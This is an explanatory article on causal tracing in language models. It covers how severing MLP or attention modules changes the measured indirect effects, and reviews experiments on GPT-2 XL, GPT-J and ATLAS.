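# Severing transformer modules in causal tracing: what it measures and what could distort it

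## What does causal tracing measure?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model matter for a particular answer. An experimenter damages the part of the prompt that names the subject, so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores one internal state to its value on the undamaged prompt and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object, "Seattle".

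Causal tracing produces one number for each internal state. Interpreting that number requires knowing how the model passes information from layer to layer.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in almost all current language models. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through 48 layers, each containing an attention module and an MLP module. The attention module moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weighted mixture of information from only that token and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) module, a small two-layer network, processes each token's vector separately.

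Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes an output of the same length, and the layer adds both outputs to what was already there:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the attention module's output, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the MLP module's output. In GPT-2 the attention module runs first, so the MLP module's input is the previous layer's state plus the attention output. In some other models, such as GPT-J, the two modules run in parallel.

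Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. If one writes the equation out from the first layer upwards, the state after layer $l$ turns out to be a plain sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

After layer 15, the residual stream is the sum of one embedding and thirty module outputs. The stream does no processing itself, so whatever a module adds stays there until a later module cancels it. But each module computes its output from the sum so far, so changing an early term generally changes the later ones. Most of the difficulties with causal tracing result from this dependence.

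After the last layer, the model converts only the state of the last token, here "downtown", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Anything the model computes at "Space Needle" can affect the prediction only if attention carries it to "downtown", in one step or several.

### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes the unaltered prompt. The experimenter records the state of every token after every layer, along with the probability of "Seattle".

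The corrupted run uses the same prompt, except that the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with three times the spread of the embeddings themselves, and repeated the procedure with ten draws for each prompt. The words "is in downtown" keep their proper embeddings. The model therefore still has the relation but has lost much of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. (Some teaching material differs here: Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a course page on the method, has the noise going onto all tokens. In the published experiments it goes onto the subject.)

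The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one token and one layer, the experimenter overwrites the state with the one from the clean run, and the model then computes as usual. If "Seattle" regains much of its probability even though the rest of the subject is still noisy, the restored state contains something the answer depends on. The experimenter repeats this for every token and layer, which gives a grid of numbers, usually drawn as a heat map.

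The architecture alone determines some entries in the grid, so only the others are informative. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the tokens before the subject have the same states in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them changes nothing. The same holds for "is", "in" and "downtown" before the first layer, because the noise has not reached them yet. Restoring the last token's state after the last layer brings back the full clean probability, because the output depends only on that state.

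The restored run directly repairs only one state. Suppose the experimenter restores the last token of "Space Needle" after layer 15. In layer 16, the attention module at that token mixes the clean state with information from the subject's earlier tokens, which are still noisy. So after layer 16 the state at the restored token will usually differ again from its clean value. The restored run is therefore a hybrid of the clean and corrupted runs, and the recovery measures how much one clean state can do in an otherwise corrupted run.

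### Total effect and indirect effect

Write $o$ for the right answer, $\mathbb{P}[o]$ for its probability in the clean run, $\mathbb{P}_{*}[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ for its probability in the run that restores state $h$. Meng and colleagues define two quantities:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_{*}[o]$$

$$\text{IE}(h) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - \mathbb{P}_{*}[o]$$

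The total effect (TE) is the drop in probability that the noise causes. The indirect effect (IE) is the part of that drop that restoring $h$ reverses.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The Louvre is in the city of", and the probability of "Paris" is 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. The total effect is then 0.50. If restoring the state of the last subject token after layer 15 raises the probability to 0.35, the indirect effect of that state is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, half the total effect. If restoring the state of the token "in" after the same layer gives 0.12, its indirect effect is 0.02. If restoring a third state gives 0.07, its indirect effect is −0.03, so the clean state made the answer slightly less likely than the noisy one did. Meng and colleagues found some negative values in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

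A single prompt is weak evidence, so experimenters average the indirect effect over many prompts. Because prompts differ in length, experimenters compute a separate average for each layer and token role, such as the last subject token or the last token of the prompt. Each average is called an average indirect effect (AIE). Meng and colleagues used 1000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The AIE doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. An AIE of 0.10 could mean that every prompt recovers 0.10, or that one prompt in four recovers 0.40 and the others recover nothing.

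The method has hardly changed since. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) uses the same three runs and the same difference on a model that handles speech as well as text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports recovery as a percentage, $100 \times \text{IE}/\text{TE}$, which would be 50% for the Louvre state above.

### Where the indirect effect comes from

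The terms come from causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's effect runs through some intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To get the total effect of the drug, one compares patients with it and without it. To get the indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives each patient as much aspirin as he would have taken had he been on the drug. Any change in recovery must then be due to the aspirin. In Pearl's notation, with $x$ for the drug, $x^*$ for no drug, $Z_x$ for the aspirin intake under the drug and $Y$ for recovery:

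$$\text{NIE} = E(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

The N stands for "natural", because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have under the drug, not one the experimenter picks. For the natural direct effect, the patient instead gets the drug while the aspirin is held at the level they take without it. Robins and Greenland defined this direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition and changed the name. Causal tracing has the same form as Pearl's indirect effect. The clean subject corresponds to the drug, the noisy subject to no drug, and the restored state to the aspirin.

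These quantities are hard to estimate with patients, because nobody can observe the same person both on and off the drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the analysis to language models, which avoid this problem because one can rerun the same prompt under any intervention. They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron (a single number within a state), they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes with "man". They ran a similar experiment on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an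 attention module, using sentences in which "she" became "he". In the small version of GPT-2, ten heads together had as much effect as all 144.

Meng and colleagues kept the logic of Vig and colleagues' method, but they added noise to the input instead of changing a word, and measured the effect as a difference in probability instead of a ratio. They also restored a token's whole state at once, whereas Vig and colleagues had set the values of neurons and attention heads.

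Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but need not in general, and a transformer is not linear. So an indirect effect of 0.25 out of a total of 0.50 does not mean that other paths account for the remaining 0.25. (Meng and colleagues examined the direct effect but set it aside because they found it noisy and uninformative.) The indirect effects of different states can't be added together either. The state after layer 15 contains the state after layer 14 as one of its terms, so restoring either one probably restores much of the same information.

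### What a restored state leaves open

Causal tracing measures the indirect effect of individual states, but Meng and colleagues wanted to know which modules recall the fact. A heat map of these effects makes the inference from states to modules look more direct than it is.

If a prompt's subject is a single token, restoring that token's embedding before any module has run removes all the noise and makes the restored run identical to the clean run. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, even though no module has contributed to the restored state, so any modules that recall the fact must do so afterwards. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) describes a related problem with whole layers. Setting the states of all tokens in any one layer to their values on another input makes the model produce exactly its output on that other input. Causal tracing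 avoids this extreme case by restoring one token at a time, but a large effect can still come from what the model does with the state later on.

That can happen in several ways. The restored vector stays in the stream at its own token, where attention modules in any later layer can carry parts of it to the tokens that follow. It is also part of the input to every later MLP and attention module at the same token, so it changes their outputs. These changes go back into the stream and affect further modules.

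*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to the wider family of methods that swap internal states between runs, notes that patching a component usually affects all components in later layers. The word "indirect" can obscure this. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) calls the effect of changing one node in a network its *total* effect, because it includes both the direct connection to the output and the routes through other nodes. The two terms are compatible because the effect is indirect relative to the subject of the prompt, whose influence passes through the restored state, and total relative to the restored state itself.

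Suppose that restoring the state of the last subject token after layer 15 recovers half of the lost probability of "Seattle". That state may only identify the Space Needle, with MLP modules in the next layers adding the information that it stands in Seattle. Alternatively, earlier layers may have already added "Seattle" to the residual stream, in which case the later MLP modules at that token make no difference and attention copies the answer to the end of the prompt. Both explanations are compatible with the same indirect effect, but they place the recall in different modules.

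To tell the accounts apart, one has to interfere with the later modules. Restoring only a module's output instead of the whole state is not enough, because that output still acts through everything that comes after it. Meng and colleagues restored the state as before but held the outputs of the MLP modules at that token at their corrupted-run values, then measured how much of the recovery remained.

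## How is a module severed, and which paths remain?

To sever the MLP modules at one token, the experimenter runs the damaged prompt twice. In the first run, they record those modules' outputs. In the second, they restore a clean state at that token and add the recorded outputs to the stream in place of the ones the modules would now compute. The model's weights do not change, and the modules at all other tokens run normally.

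### The procedure

GPT-2 splits "The Space Needle is in downtown" into seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, reproduced the ordinary three runs on this prompt and put noise on the first four tokens, so the last subject token is the fragment "le". GPT-2 XL gave "Seattle" a probability of 97.6% in the clean run and 2.6% in the corrupted run. (In the corrupted run, the ten likeliest tokens were all names of cities or the beginnings of names, such as "Los" and "San". The model could still tell that the prompt asks for a city.)

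To measure how much the state of "le" after layer $l$ can do without the MLP modules at "le", the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the unaltered prompt and store the state of "le" after layer $l$.
2. Draw the noise, add it to the embeddings of the four subject tokens and run the model. Store the output of every MLP module at "le", along with the probability of "Seattle".
3. Start a new run from the same noisy embeddings.
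4. At the end of layer $l$, overwrite the state of "le" with the clean one from step 1.
5. In every later layer, let the attention module at "le" compute as usual, but replace the MLP module's output at "le" with the one from step 2.
6. Read off the probability of "Seattle" at the end and subtract the corrupted-run probability.

Without step 5, this is ordinary causal tracing. The result is the indirect effect in the severed graph:

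$$\text{IE}_{\text{sev}}(h) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h,\,\text{frozen } m}[o] - \mathbb{P}_{*}[o]$$

The gap is the ordinary indirect effect minus this one. Both subtract the same corrupted-run probability, so it cancels:

$$\text{gap}(h) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h,\,\text{frozen } m}[o]$$

In every layer of the severed graph, the frozen MLP module still adds a vector to the stream, the one it produced when the subject was noisy, even though Meng and colleagues sometimes describe these modules as "disabled". Setting the outputs to zero instead would change the run even if the experimenter restored no state. Freezing the outputs and restoring nothing reproduces the corrupted run, so the same baseline $\mathbb{P}_{*}[o]$ works for both graphs.

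The procedure freezes all the later MLP modules at the token together. Freezing one at a time would probably show little, because Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP module generally had a negligible effect.

### What happens to the restored state

Write $i$ for the token whose state the experimenter restores, an asterisk for values from the corrupted run, and a hat for values that the severed run computes afresh. At any layer $k$ after layer $l$, the state of token $i$ is

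$$\hat h_i^{(k)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} \hat a_i^{(j)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} m_{i*}^{(j)}$$

This is the clean state, plus the recomputed attention outputs, plus the frozen MLP outputs. In the corrupted run, the state at the same place is

$$h_{i*}^{(k)} = h_{i*}^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} a_{i*}^{(j)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} m_{i*}^{(j)}$$

The MLP terms are identical, so they disappear when one subtracts the second equation from the first:

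$$\hat h_i^{(k)} - h_{i*}^{(k)} = \left(h_i^{(l)} - h_{i*}^{(l)}\right) + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(\hat a_i^{(j)} - a_{i*}^{(j)}\right)$$

The first bracket is the change the experimenter made at layer $l$. It appears in full at every later layer, because the residual connection carries it forward whatever the modules do. The sum contains the changes that the restoration causes in the attention outputs at token $i$. In the intact graph there would be another sum, of the changes in the MLP outputs, and the severed graph sets that sum to zero. (The attention changes will generally differ between the two graphs as well, since in the intact graph attention also responds to the changed MLP outputs.)

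So severing doesn't cut the residual connection. What it cuts is the MLP module's dependence on the stream. Meng and colleagues write the output of the MLP module in layer $j$ as

$$m_i^{(j)} = W_{proj}^{(j)}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}^{(j)}\,\gamma\!\left(h_i^{(j-1)} + a_i^{(j)}\right)\right)$$

where $\gamma$ rescales the vector to a standard size, $W_{fc}$ and $W_{proj}$ are the weight matrices of the module's two layers, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function between them. Everything on the right except $h_i^{(j-1)} + a_i^{(j)}$ is fixed once the model is trained. Freezing the output therefore has the same result as letting the module run on the input it had in the corrupted run. The stream at token $i$ contains the clean state, but the MLP modules at that token behave as though the restoration had never happened.

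### The paths that survive and the paths that are cut

A path here is a chain of dependencies from the restored state to the probability of the answer. Four kinds of link remain in the severed graph.

- The residual connection at token $i$ carries the restored state up to the last layer. This link is enough by itself only if $i$ is also the last token of the prompt.
- The attention modules at token $i$ respond to the restored state, which affects how much weight each token gets and is also part of the material that they mix.
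- Attention modules at later tokens can read token $i$ in any layer after $l$.
- The MLP modules at those later tokens run normally, so they can process whatever attention brings them from token $i$.

Severing removes every path that goes through an MLP module at token $i$ after the restoration. The removed paths include the short one in which an MLP module in layer 16 adds the city to the stream and attention copies it to the end of the prompt. They also include longer ones, in which the restored state changes an attention output at "le", which changes an MLP output at "le", which in turn changes the attention weights at "downtown".

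There are a great many such chains. If 32 layers follow the restored state, they contain 64 modules at that token, and a path to the token's final state can go through or past each one. That makes $2^{64}$ paths, of which only $2^{32}$, or about one in four billion, avoid all the MLP modules. (The count says nothing about how much of the effect each path carries. A single path through the residual connection can matter more than billions of others.)

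Meng and colleagues describe the surviving paths as those that "avoid MLP computations", but this is true only at token $i$. The MLP modules at "downtown" are still active in the severed graph. If the model moved the subject's identity to the end of the prompt and looked up the city there, severing the MLP modules at "le" might change very little, even though an MLP module recalled the city.

### Severing attention instead

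For comparison, Meng and colleagues ran the same experiment on the attention modules. The experimenter records the attention outputs at token $i$ in the corrupted run, restores a clean state, and this time holds the attention outputs fixed while the MLP modules recompute. Writing a check mark for the recomputed values, the state is

$$\check h_i^{(k)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} a_{i*}^{(j)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} \check m_i^{(j)}$$

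An attention module moves information between tokens, so it matters which of its outputs the experimenter freezes. The attention output at "le" carries information from "le" itself and from earlier tokens. Information that moves from "le" to "downtown" is part of the attention output at "downtown", which is not frozen. If the experimenter also froze attention at the later tokens, no information could move from "le" to them, and the indirect effect would be zero for every layer, regardless of what the model had stored there.

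The two severed graphs therefore differ only at token $i$:

| Link | MLP severed at token $i$ | Attention severed at token $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection at token $i$ | whole | whole |
| Attention outputs at token $i$ | recomputed | frozen |
| MLP outputs at token $i$ | frozen | recomputed |
| Later tokens reading token $i$ | open | open |
| MLP modules at later tokens | recomputed | recomputed |

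Earlier tokens don't appear in the table because they cannot read token $i$.

### Why this is a path-specific effect

A path-specific effect is the part of a change's effect that travels along a chosen set of paths. To measure it, one lets the change act along those paths and holds every other link at its value without the change. Freezing the MLP outputs does this because the attention modules and the residual connection still receive the restored state, while the MLP modules at token $i$ act as if they had received the corrupted one.

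If the restored state is the drug in Pearl's example and the MLP outputs are the aspirin, the effect measured in the severed graph is the *direct* effect of the drug. So what Meng and colleagues call an indirect effect in this graph is both an indirect effect of the subject, measured through the restored state, and a direct effect of the restored state with respect to the MLP modules at its token.

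Severing lets a changed state affect everything except the chosen modules, whereas path patching, a related technique, usually lets it affect only one chosen component and holds the rest fixed.

The definition covers the paths that remain in the severed graph. The gap includes any effect that appears only when the restored state and the changed MLP outputs occur together, so it is not necessarily the path-specific effect of the cut paths alone.

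### A three-layer example

In a toy model with three layers, the stream at each token holds two numbers. The first represents whether the model has identified the subject, and the second represents whether it has the attribute, here the city. At the last subject token, the clean embedding is (1, 0) and the noisy one is (0, 0).

At the subject token, the MLP module in layer 2 copies the first number into the second, so an input of (1, 0) produces (0, 1), and an input of (0, 0) produces (0, 0). In layer 3, attention copies the second number from the subject token to the last token of the prompt, where it becomes the score for the right answer. No other module adds anything. The clean run therefore gives a score of 1 and the corrupted run gives 0.

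| Run | State after layer 1 | Output of layer-2 MLP | State after layer 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Corrupted | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Restored after layer 1, intact graph | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Restored after layer 1, severed graph | (1, 0) | (0, 0), frozen | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Restored after layer 2, intact graph | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
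| Restored after layer 2, severed graph | (0, 0) | (0, 0), frozen | (1, 1) | 1 |

In the intact graph, restoring the state after layer 1 works as well as restoring it after layer 2, so ordinary tracing cannot show where the model adds the city. In the severed graph, the indirect effect of restoring the state after layer 1 falls from 1 to 0, while the effect of restoring it after layer 2 does not change.

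The fourth row also shows that the residual connection is intact, since the 1 that identifies the subject is still in the stream after layer 2. That 1 doesn't affect the score because the only module that could have mapped it to a city has its output frozen.

Small changes to the toy model show what the experiment can distinguish. If the MLP module in layer 1 wrote the city instead, the clean state after layer 1 would already be (1, 1), and restoring it would give a score of 1 in both graphs. This matches the other account of the Space Needle result, in which the earlier layers have already done the recall. If the attention module in layer 2 copied the first number to the second, severing the MLP modules would change nothing, but severing attention would reduce the layer-1 state's score to 0.

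Suppose the lookup happens at the end of the prompt instead. In layer 3, attention copies the first number from the subject token to the last token, and the MLP module there turns it into the city. This works within a single layer because attention runs before the MLP module in GPT-2. Severing the MLP modules at the subject token still leaves the score at 1, even though an MLP module does all the recalling. The absence of a gap therefore rules out recall only by the MLP modules at the token where the experimenter froze them.

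### Details an implementation has to settle

Meng and colleagues say that they sever the MLP computations "at token $i$", but they don't list the layers. If both passes use the same noise, freezing the MLPs in all layers gives the same result as freezing only those after layer $l$. The severed run is identical to the corrupted run up to the end of layer $l$, so the frozen outputs are the ones the modules would have produced anyway. The MLP output in layer $l$ also makes no difference, because the clean state overwrites the sum that contains it, as long as the code does the overwriting after adding that output to the stream.

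The choice of tokens matters because freezing the MLP modules at every token would also stop the later tokens from processing what they receive. In the last version of the toy model, the score would drop from 1 to 0. This result would fit the phrase "avoid MLP computations" literally, but it would no longer be specific to the last subject token.

The most delicate detail is the noise. Suppose that the experimenter records the MLP outputs under one draw of noise, A, and then starts the severed run with another draw, B. The MLP terms no longer cancel when one compares the severed run with the corrupted run under B, and the difference between the two states gains an extra term:

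$$\sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(m_{i*,A}^{(j)} - m_{i*,B}^{(j)}\right)$$

This term does not depend on the clean state, so it would be present even if the experimenter restored nothing. It could raise or lower the probability of the answer. Averaging over many draws would reduce the random part of the error, but mixing MLP outputs from one noisy subject with a stream from another could also shift the average, and more draws would not remove that shift.

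If the noise is kept the same, each draw needs its own recording, so ten draws for a prompt require ten sets of frozen outputs. Averaging the ten sets would bring the mismatch back, because the average wouldn't match any of the ten corrupted runs.

Meng and colleagues describe the frozen values as coming from the "baseline corrupted state", which suggests that both passes use the same noise draw, though they don't say so explicitly. Their code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), includes a causal-tracing notebook, but its README doesn't explain how to freeze modules or reuse the noise. Arora's reimplementation starts the random-number generator from the same seed whenever it sets up the corruption, so every run gets identical noise. It uses one draw and has no severed run, but the same approach would work for a severed run.

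To test for a mismatch, the experimenter can freeze all the MLP outputs at the token, restore nothing, and check that the probability of the answer equals the corrupted-run probability, apart from rounding error. If it doesn't, the two passes probably differ in their noise, or the code is inserting the recorded outputs in the wrong place. This test can't detect whether the code has frozen the wrong token, because freezing any token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values also reproduces the corrupted run. To detect that error, the experimenter has to restore a state and confirm that the MLP outputs at its token stay the same while those at later tokens change.

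Layer numbers are also easy to misread. The equations above count layers from 1, but Meng and colleagues count from 0 in their results by layer, so their layer 15 is the sixteenth layer, with 32 more after it. There is a similar shift in the experiments that restore the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP modules at once. Meng and colleagues describe a window from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it, whereas Arora's code uses five below to four above. A one-layer shift makes little difference on a broad curve, but it could matter when comparing a peak in one experiment with the layer at which a gap closes in another.

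The same six steps work for GPT-2 and GPT-J, but they don't cut exactly the same paths, because the two models arrange the modules within a layer differently. In GPT-2, freezing the MLP output also removes the path from attention to MLP within the same layer. (A footnote by Meng and colleagues puts attention after the MLP module, but in their equation the MLP module takes the attention output as input.) In GPT-J, the two modules run in parallel, so that path doesn't exist and an attention output can reach an MLP module only in a later layer.

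## What have experiments with severed modules found?

Researchers ran most of the severed-module experiments between 2022 and 2024, and the newest model they tested dates from 2023. Meng and colleagues ran the first experiment on GPT-2 XL. They began with ordinary causal tracing, and those results are needed to interpret the severed one.

### Ordinary tracing on GPT-2 XL

To find facts that GPT-2 XL predicts correctly, Meng and colleagues had the model continue sentences from CounterFact, their dataset of about 20,000 facts. They kept a text if the right object appeared before any other capitalised word, and cut it off just before the object. They then sampled 1,000 of the resulting prompts. The right answer was the model's most probable prediction on these prompts, but its average probability was only 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject lowered this average to 8.47%.

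| What the experimenter restored | Average probability of the right answer | Gain over the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (corrupted run) | 8.47% | none |
| State of the last subject token after layer 15 | about 17.2% | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs at the last subject token, around layer 17 | 15.0% | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs at the last subject token | about 10.1% | 1.6 points |
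| Ten attention outputs at the last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 16.5% | about 8.0 points |
| Everything (clean run) | 27.0% | 18.6 points |

(The entries with "about" follow from the others by arithmetic.)

Restoring a single state at the last subject token therefore recovered almost half of the lost probability. The appendix, however, lists the average probability after restoring a state near layer 15 as 15.0%, which would be a gain of 6.5 points instead of 8.7. It also lists 15.0% for the ten MLP outputs, which matches their reported gain. The MLP figure was probably used in both places by mistake, and 8.7 points is probably the right gain for the state, but the text doesn't confirm this.

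The best layer also varies between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the average probability was 19.5%. Picking the best layer for each prompt afterwards always gives a higher average than using one fixed layer, so this figure is not comparable with the AIE.

The ten-layer rows come from Meng and colleagues' first attempt to separate the modules. Restoring one module's output at a time had almost no effect, probably because the decisive information builds up over many layers and restoring a single output leaves the others noisy. So they restored ten neighbouring outputs together, a width that later critics questioned. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had about four times the effect of restoring attention outputs, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

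Indirect effects aren't additive, so the 6.6 and 1.6 points can't be read as shares of the 8.7. The ten-layer results also don't show whether the effect of a clean state from layer 5, for example, depends on the later MLP modules.

### Early and late states in the severed graph

Meng and colleagues severed the MLP modules and measured the effect of restoring the state at the last subject token, one layer at a time. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Across the layers in between, the effect with severing rose towards the effect without it. They saw no such transition when they severed the attention modules instead. They reported the comparison in a bar chart and in words, but gave no numerical AIE for any layer in the severed graph.

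This pattern matches the toy model in which the MLP module in layer 2 adds the city. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP modules in the middle layers are essential for recalling a fact. They proposed that each of these modules takes an encoding of the subject and outputs some of the subject's properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt.

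The same group repeated the experiment on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022). They used 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly, with ten noise samples per fact. Severing the MLP modules again opened a large gap at the early layers, and the gap shrank after layer 8. Severing attention did not shift the curve.

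The attention result was more surprising in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL. Restoring ten attention outputs at once in GPT-J had a strong effect in the earliest layers at the last subject token, so it seemed that attention there might do the recall. Meng and colleagues suggested that these modules combine the tokens of the name, and they took the severed result as evidence that attention does not do the recall itself. The two findings are compatible because, except at the very lowest layers, the severed run starts from a clean state in which attention has already gathered the name, so freezing attention from then on removes little of that work.

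### Prompts that break the pattern

Individual traces vary a good deal, which the averages don't show. Meng and colleagues published ten individual traces, each at one subject token, with and without the MLP modules. Five of them don't fit the average pattern. In the other five, as in the average, the effect of the early states vanishes without the MLPs and the effect of the later states survives.

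Four of those five traces come from two prompts in which the important part of the name is its first word rather than its last token. In the prompt about the location of "Mitsubishi Electric", restoring the states of "Mitsubishi" has a decisive effect, but restoring those of "Electric" does not. For "Madame de Montesson", the decisive word is "Madame". In one of these two cases, the effect at the last subject token is negative. In the remaining trace, the last token has only a weak effect, and no other token of the name has a strong one.

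Some of the ordinary traces look similar. The model seems to identify the maker of "Windows Media Player" from the word "Windows", and the information then appears to pass through attention at "Media". In another prompt, no part of the subject's name is decisive, and the model apparently relies on the word "performing" to predict that the person plays the piano.

For prompts like these, freezing modules at the last subject token tests the wrong place. These prompts still count towards the average, so they lower the effect at that token in both graphs. Meng and colleagues call the ten traces representative but don't report how many of the 1,000 prompts follow each pattern. The severed result is an average across prompts, and we don't know what share of individual facts it holds for.

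### Choosing layers to edit

The practical aim of both GPT studies was to change a fact by rewriting some of the model's weights. The severed curves were used to help choose which weights to rewrite.

In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues edited only the MLP module in layer 18. They chose it because it is near the centre of the range where restoring MLP outputs has the most effect, and because the severed curve suggests that the outputs change role at roughly that layer, from mostly helping later modules recognise the subject ("keys", in their terms) to increasingly acting as the recalled content ("values"). They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP modules could store any given fact, which would make the exact layer less important.

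Meng and colleagues edited a range of layers together in GPT-J because their new method, MEMIT, was meant to insert thousands of facts at once. They chose layers 3 to 8, where severing the MLP modules made the most difference. For GPT-NeoX they chose layers 6 to 10. In their own comparison on GPT-J, edits to late MLP modules or to attention modules worked considerably worse.

The rule is rough. The gap at layer 3 reflects the MLP modules in all the layers above it, not the module in layer 3, so a large gap doesn't single out the layer where it appears.

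Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) also describe the rule differently in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*. They say that MEMIT edits five layers, the last of which has the highest AIE in the severed graph. Taken literally, this rule could select quite different layers, because a state with a high effect in the severed graph no longer depends on the MLP modules above it.

Gupta and colleagues thought that a window ending at the peak leaves out too much of the curve. They illustrate this with an invented ten-layer model whose effect peaks at 0.5 in the fifth layer and falls off slowly afterwards. The effect averages 0.22 over layers 1 to 5 and 0.38 over layers 4 to 8. They therefore added the windows with the highest averages, and some neighbouring windows, to a list of candidates and chose the one that gave the best edits. On one dataset, the best edit to GPT-2 XL changed layers 6 to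 8 at the verb, although the effect there peaked at layer 5.

### Tasks other than recalling a fact

Gupta and colleagues were working on a different task from factual recall. Their models read a complete statement, such as "A man swallows a paintball", and judged whether it was plausible by answering true or false. GPT-2 XL could not do this without training. On one of the two datasets its accuracy was 51.3%, about the level of guessing, and causal tracing gave no clear pattern. After fine-tuning, the accuracy rose to 77.1% and a clear pattern appeared. (A model that guesses has little to lose when the experimenter adds noise, so there is little for a restored state to recover.)

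A statement's plausibility depends on the whole sentence, so Gupta and colleagues corrupted the subject, the verb and the object in separate experiments, each time severing modules at the last corrupted token. They used only the statements that the model judged correctly, about 236 in the dataset for which they show severed results. In all three experiments, the results with and without severed MLP modules differed clearly at the early layers.

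In GPT-2 XL, the ordinary effect peaked at layer 5 for the subject and the verb and at layer 12 for the object, all earlier than the layer 15 peak for the subject in factual recall. Gupta and colleagues took this as a sign that early layers matter more for common sense. But fine-tuning had also changed the model's weights, and the model was choosing between two answers instead of naming one of many possible objects, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences moved the peak.

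*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) is harder to reconcile with the idea that an MLP gap indicates stored knowledge. It examines ATLAS, a model that answers questions using a retrieved passage. Asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS can either recall "Stockholm" from its weights or copy a city from the passage. When the passage said that Milan became the official capital of Sweden in 1634, ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95.

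In their first experiment, Farahani and Johansson used this kind of replacement instead of noise. They ran the model on a passage containing the true answer, inserted one internal state from a run on the altered passage, and measured how far the model moved towards the false answer, using the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The passages were short template sentences, and the roughly 1,250 questions were ones ATLAS answers correctly both with and without a passage.

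The states of the object tokens, such as "Milan", had by far the largest effect. Severing the MLP modules reduced that effect substantially, mainly in the middle layers, while severing attention reduced it less. So a large MLP gap appeared even though the model was copying a word that was already in its input. Farahani and Johansson suggest that the MLP modules convert the word from the form used by the encoder, the part of ATLAS that reads the text, into one the decoder can use to write the answer. They didn't test this explanation separately, but the result shows that an effect can depend on later MLP modules even when those modules are not looking up a fact.

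In a second experiment, they left the false answer in the passage and added noise to its subject or to the words that express the relation, to test how the model judges whether the passage is relevant to the question. Both MLP and attention modules played a role at the subject and relation tokens in the early layers, and attention became more important for the object tokens in later layers. The contrast between MLP and attention was therefore weaker than in GPT-2 XL.

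Two things limit how closely we can compare this study with the earlier ones. Farahani and Johansson describe the severed results in words and charts, and they measure effects as a log ratio rather than in percentage points. They also say they stored module outputs for all tokens and then put back "all the MLP layers", so it's unclear whether they froze the MLP modules only at the token they were testing. If they froze them at every token, the gap would include processing at other tokens.

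### A model without separate MLP modules

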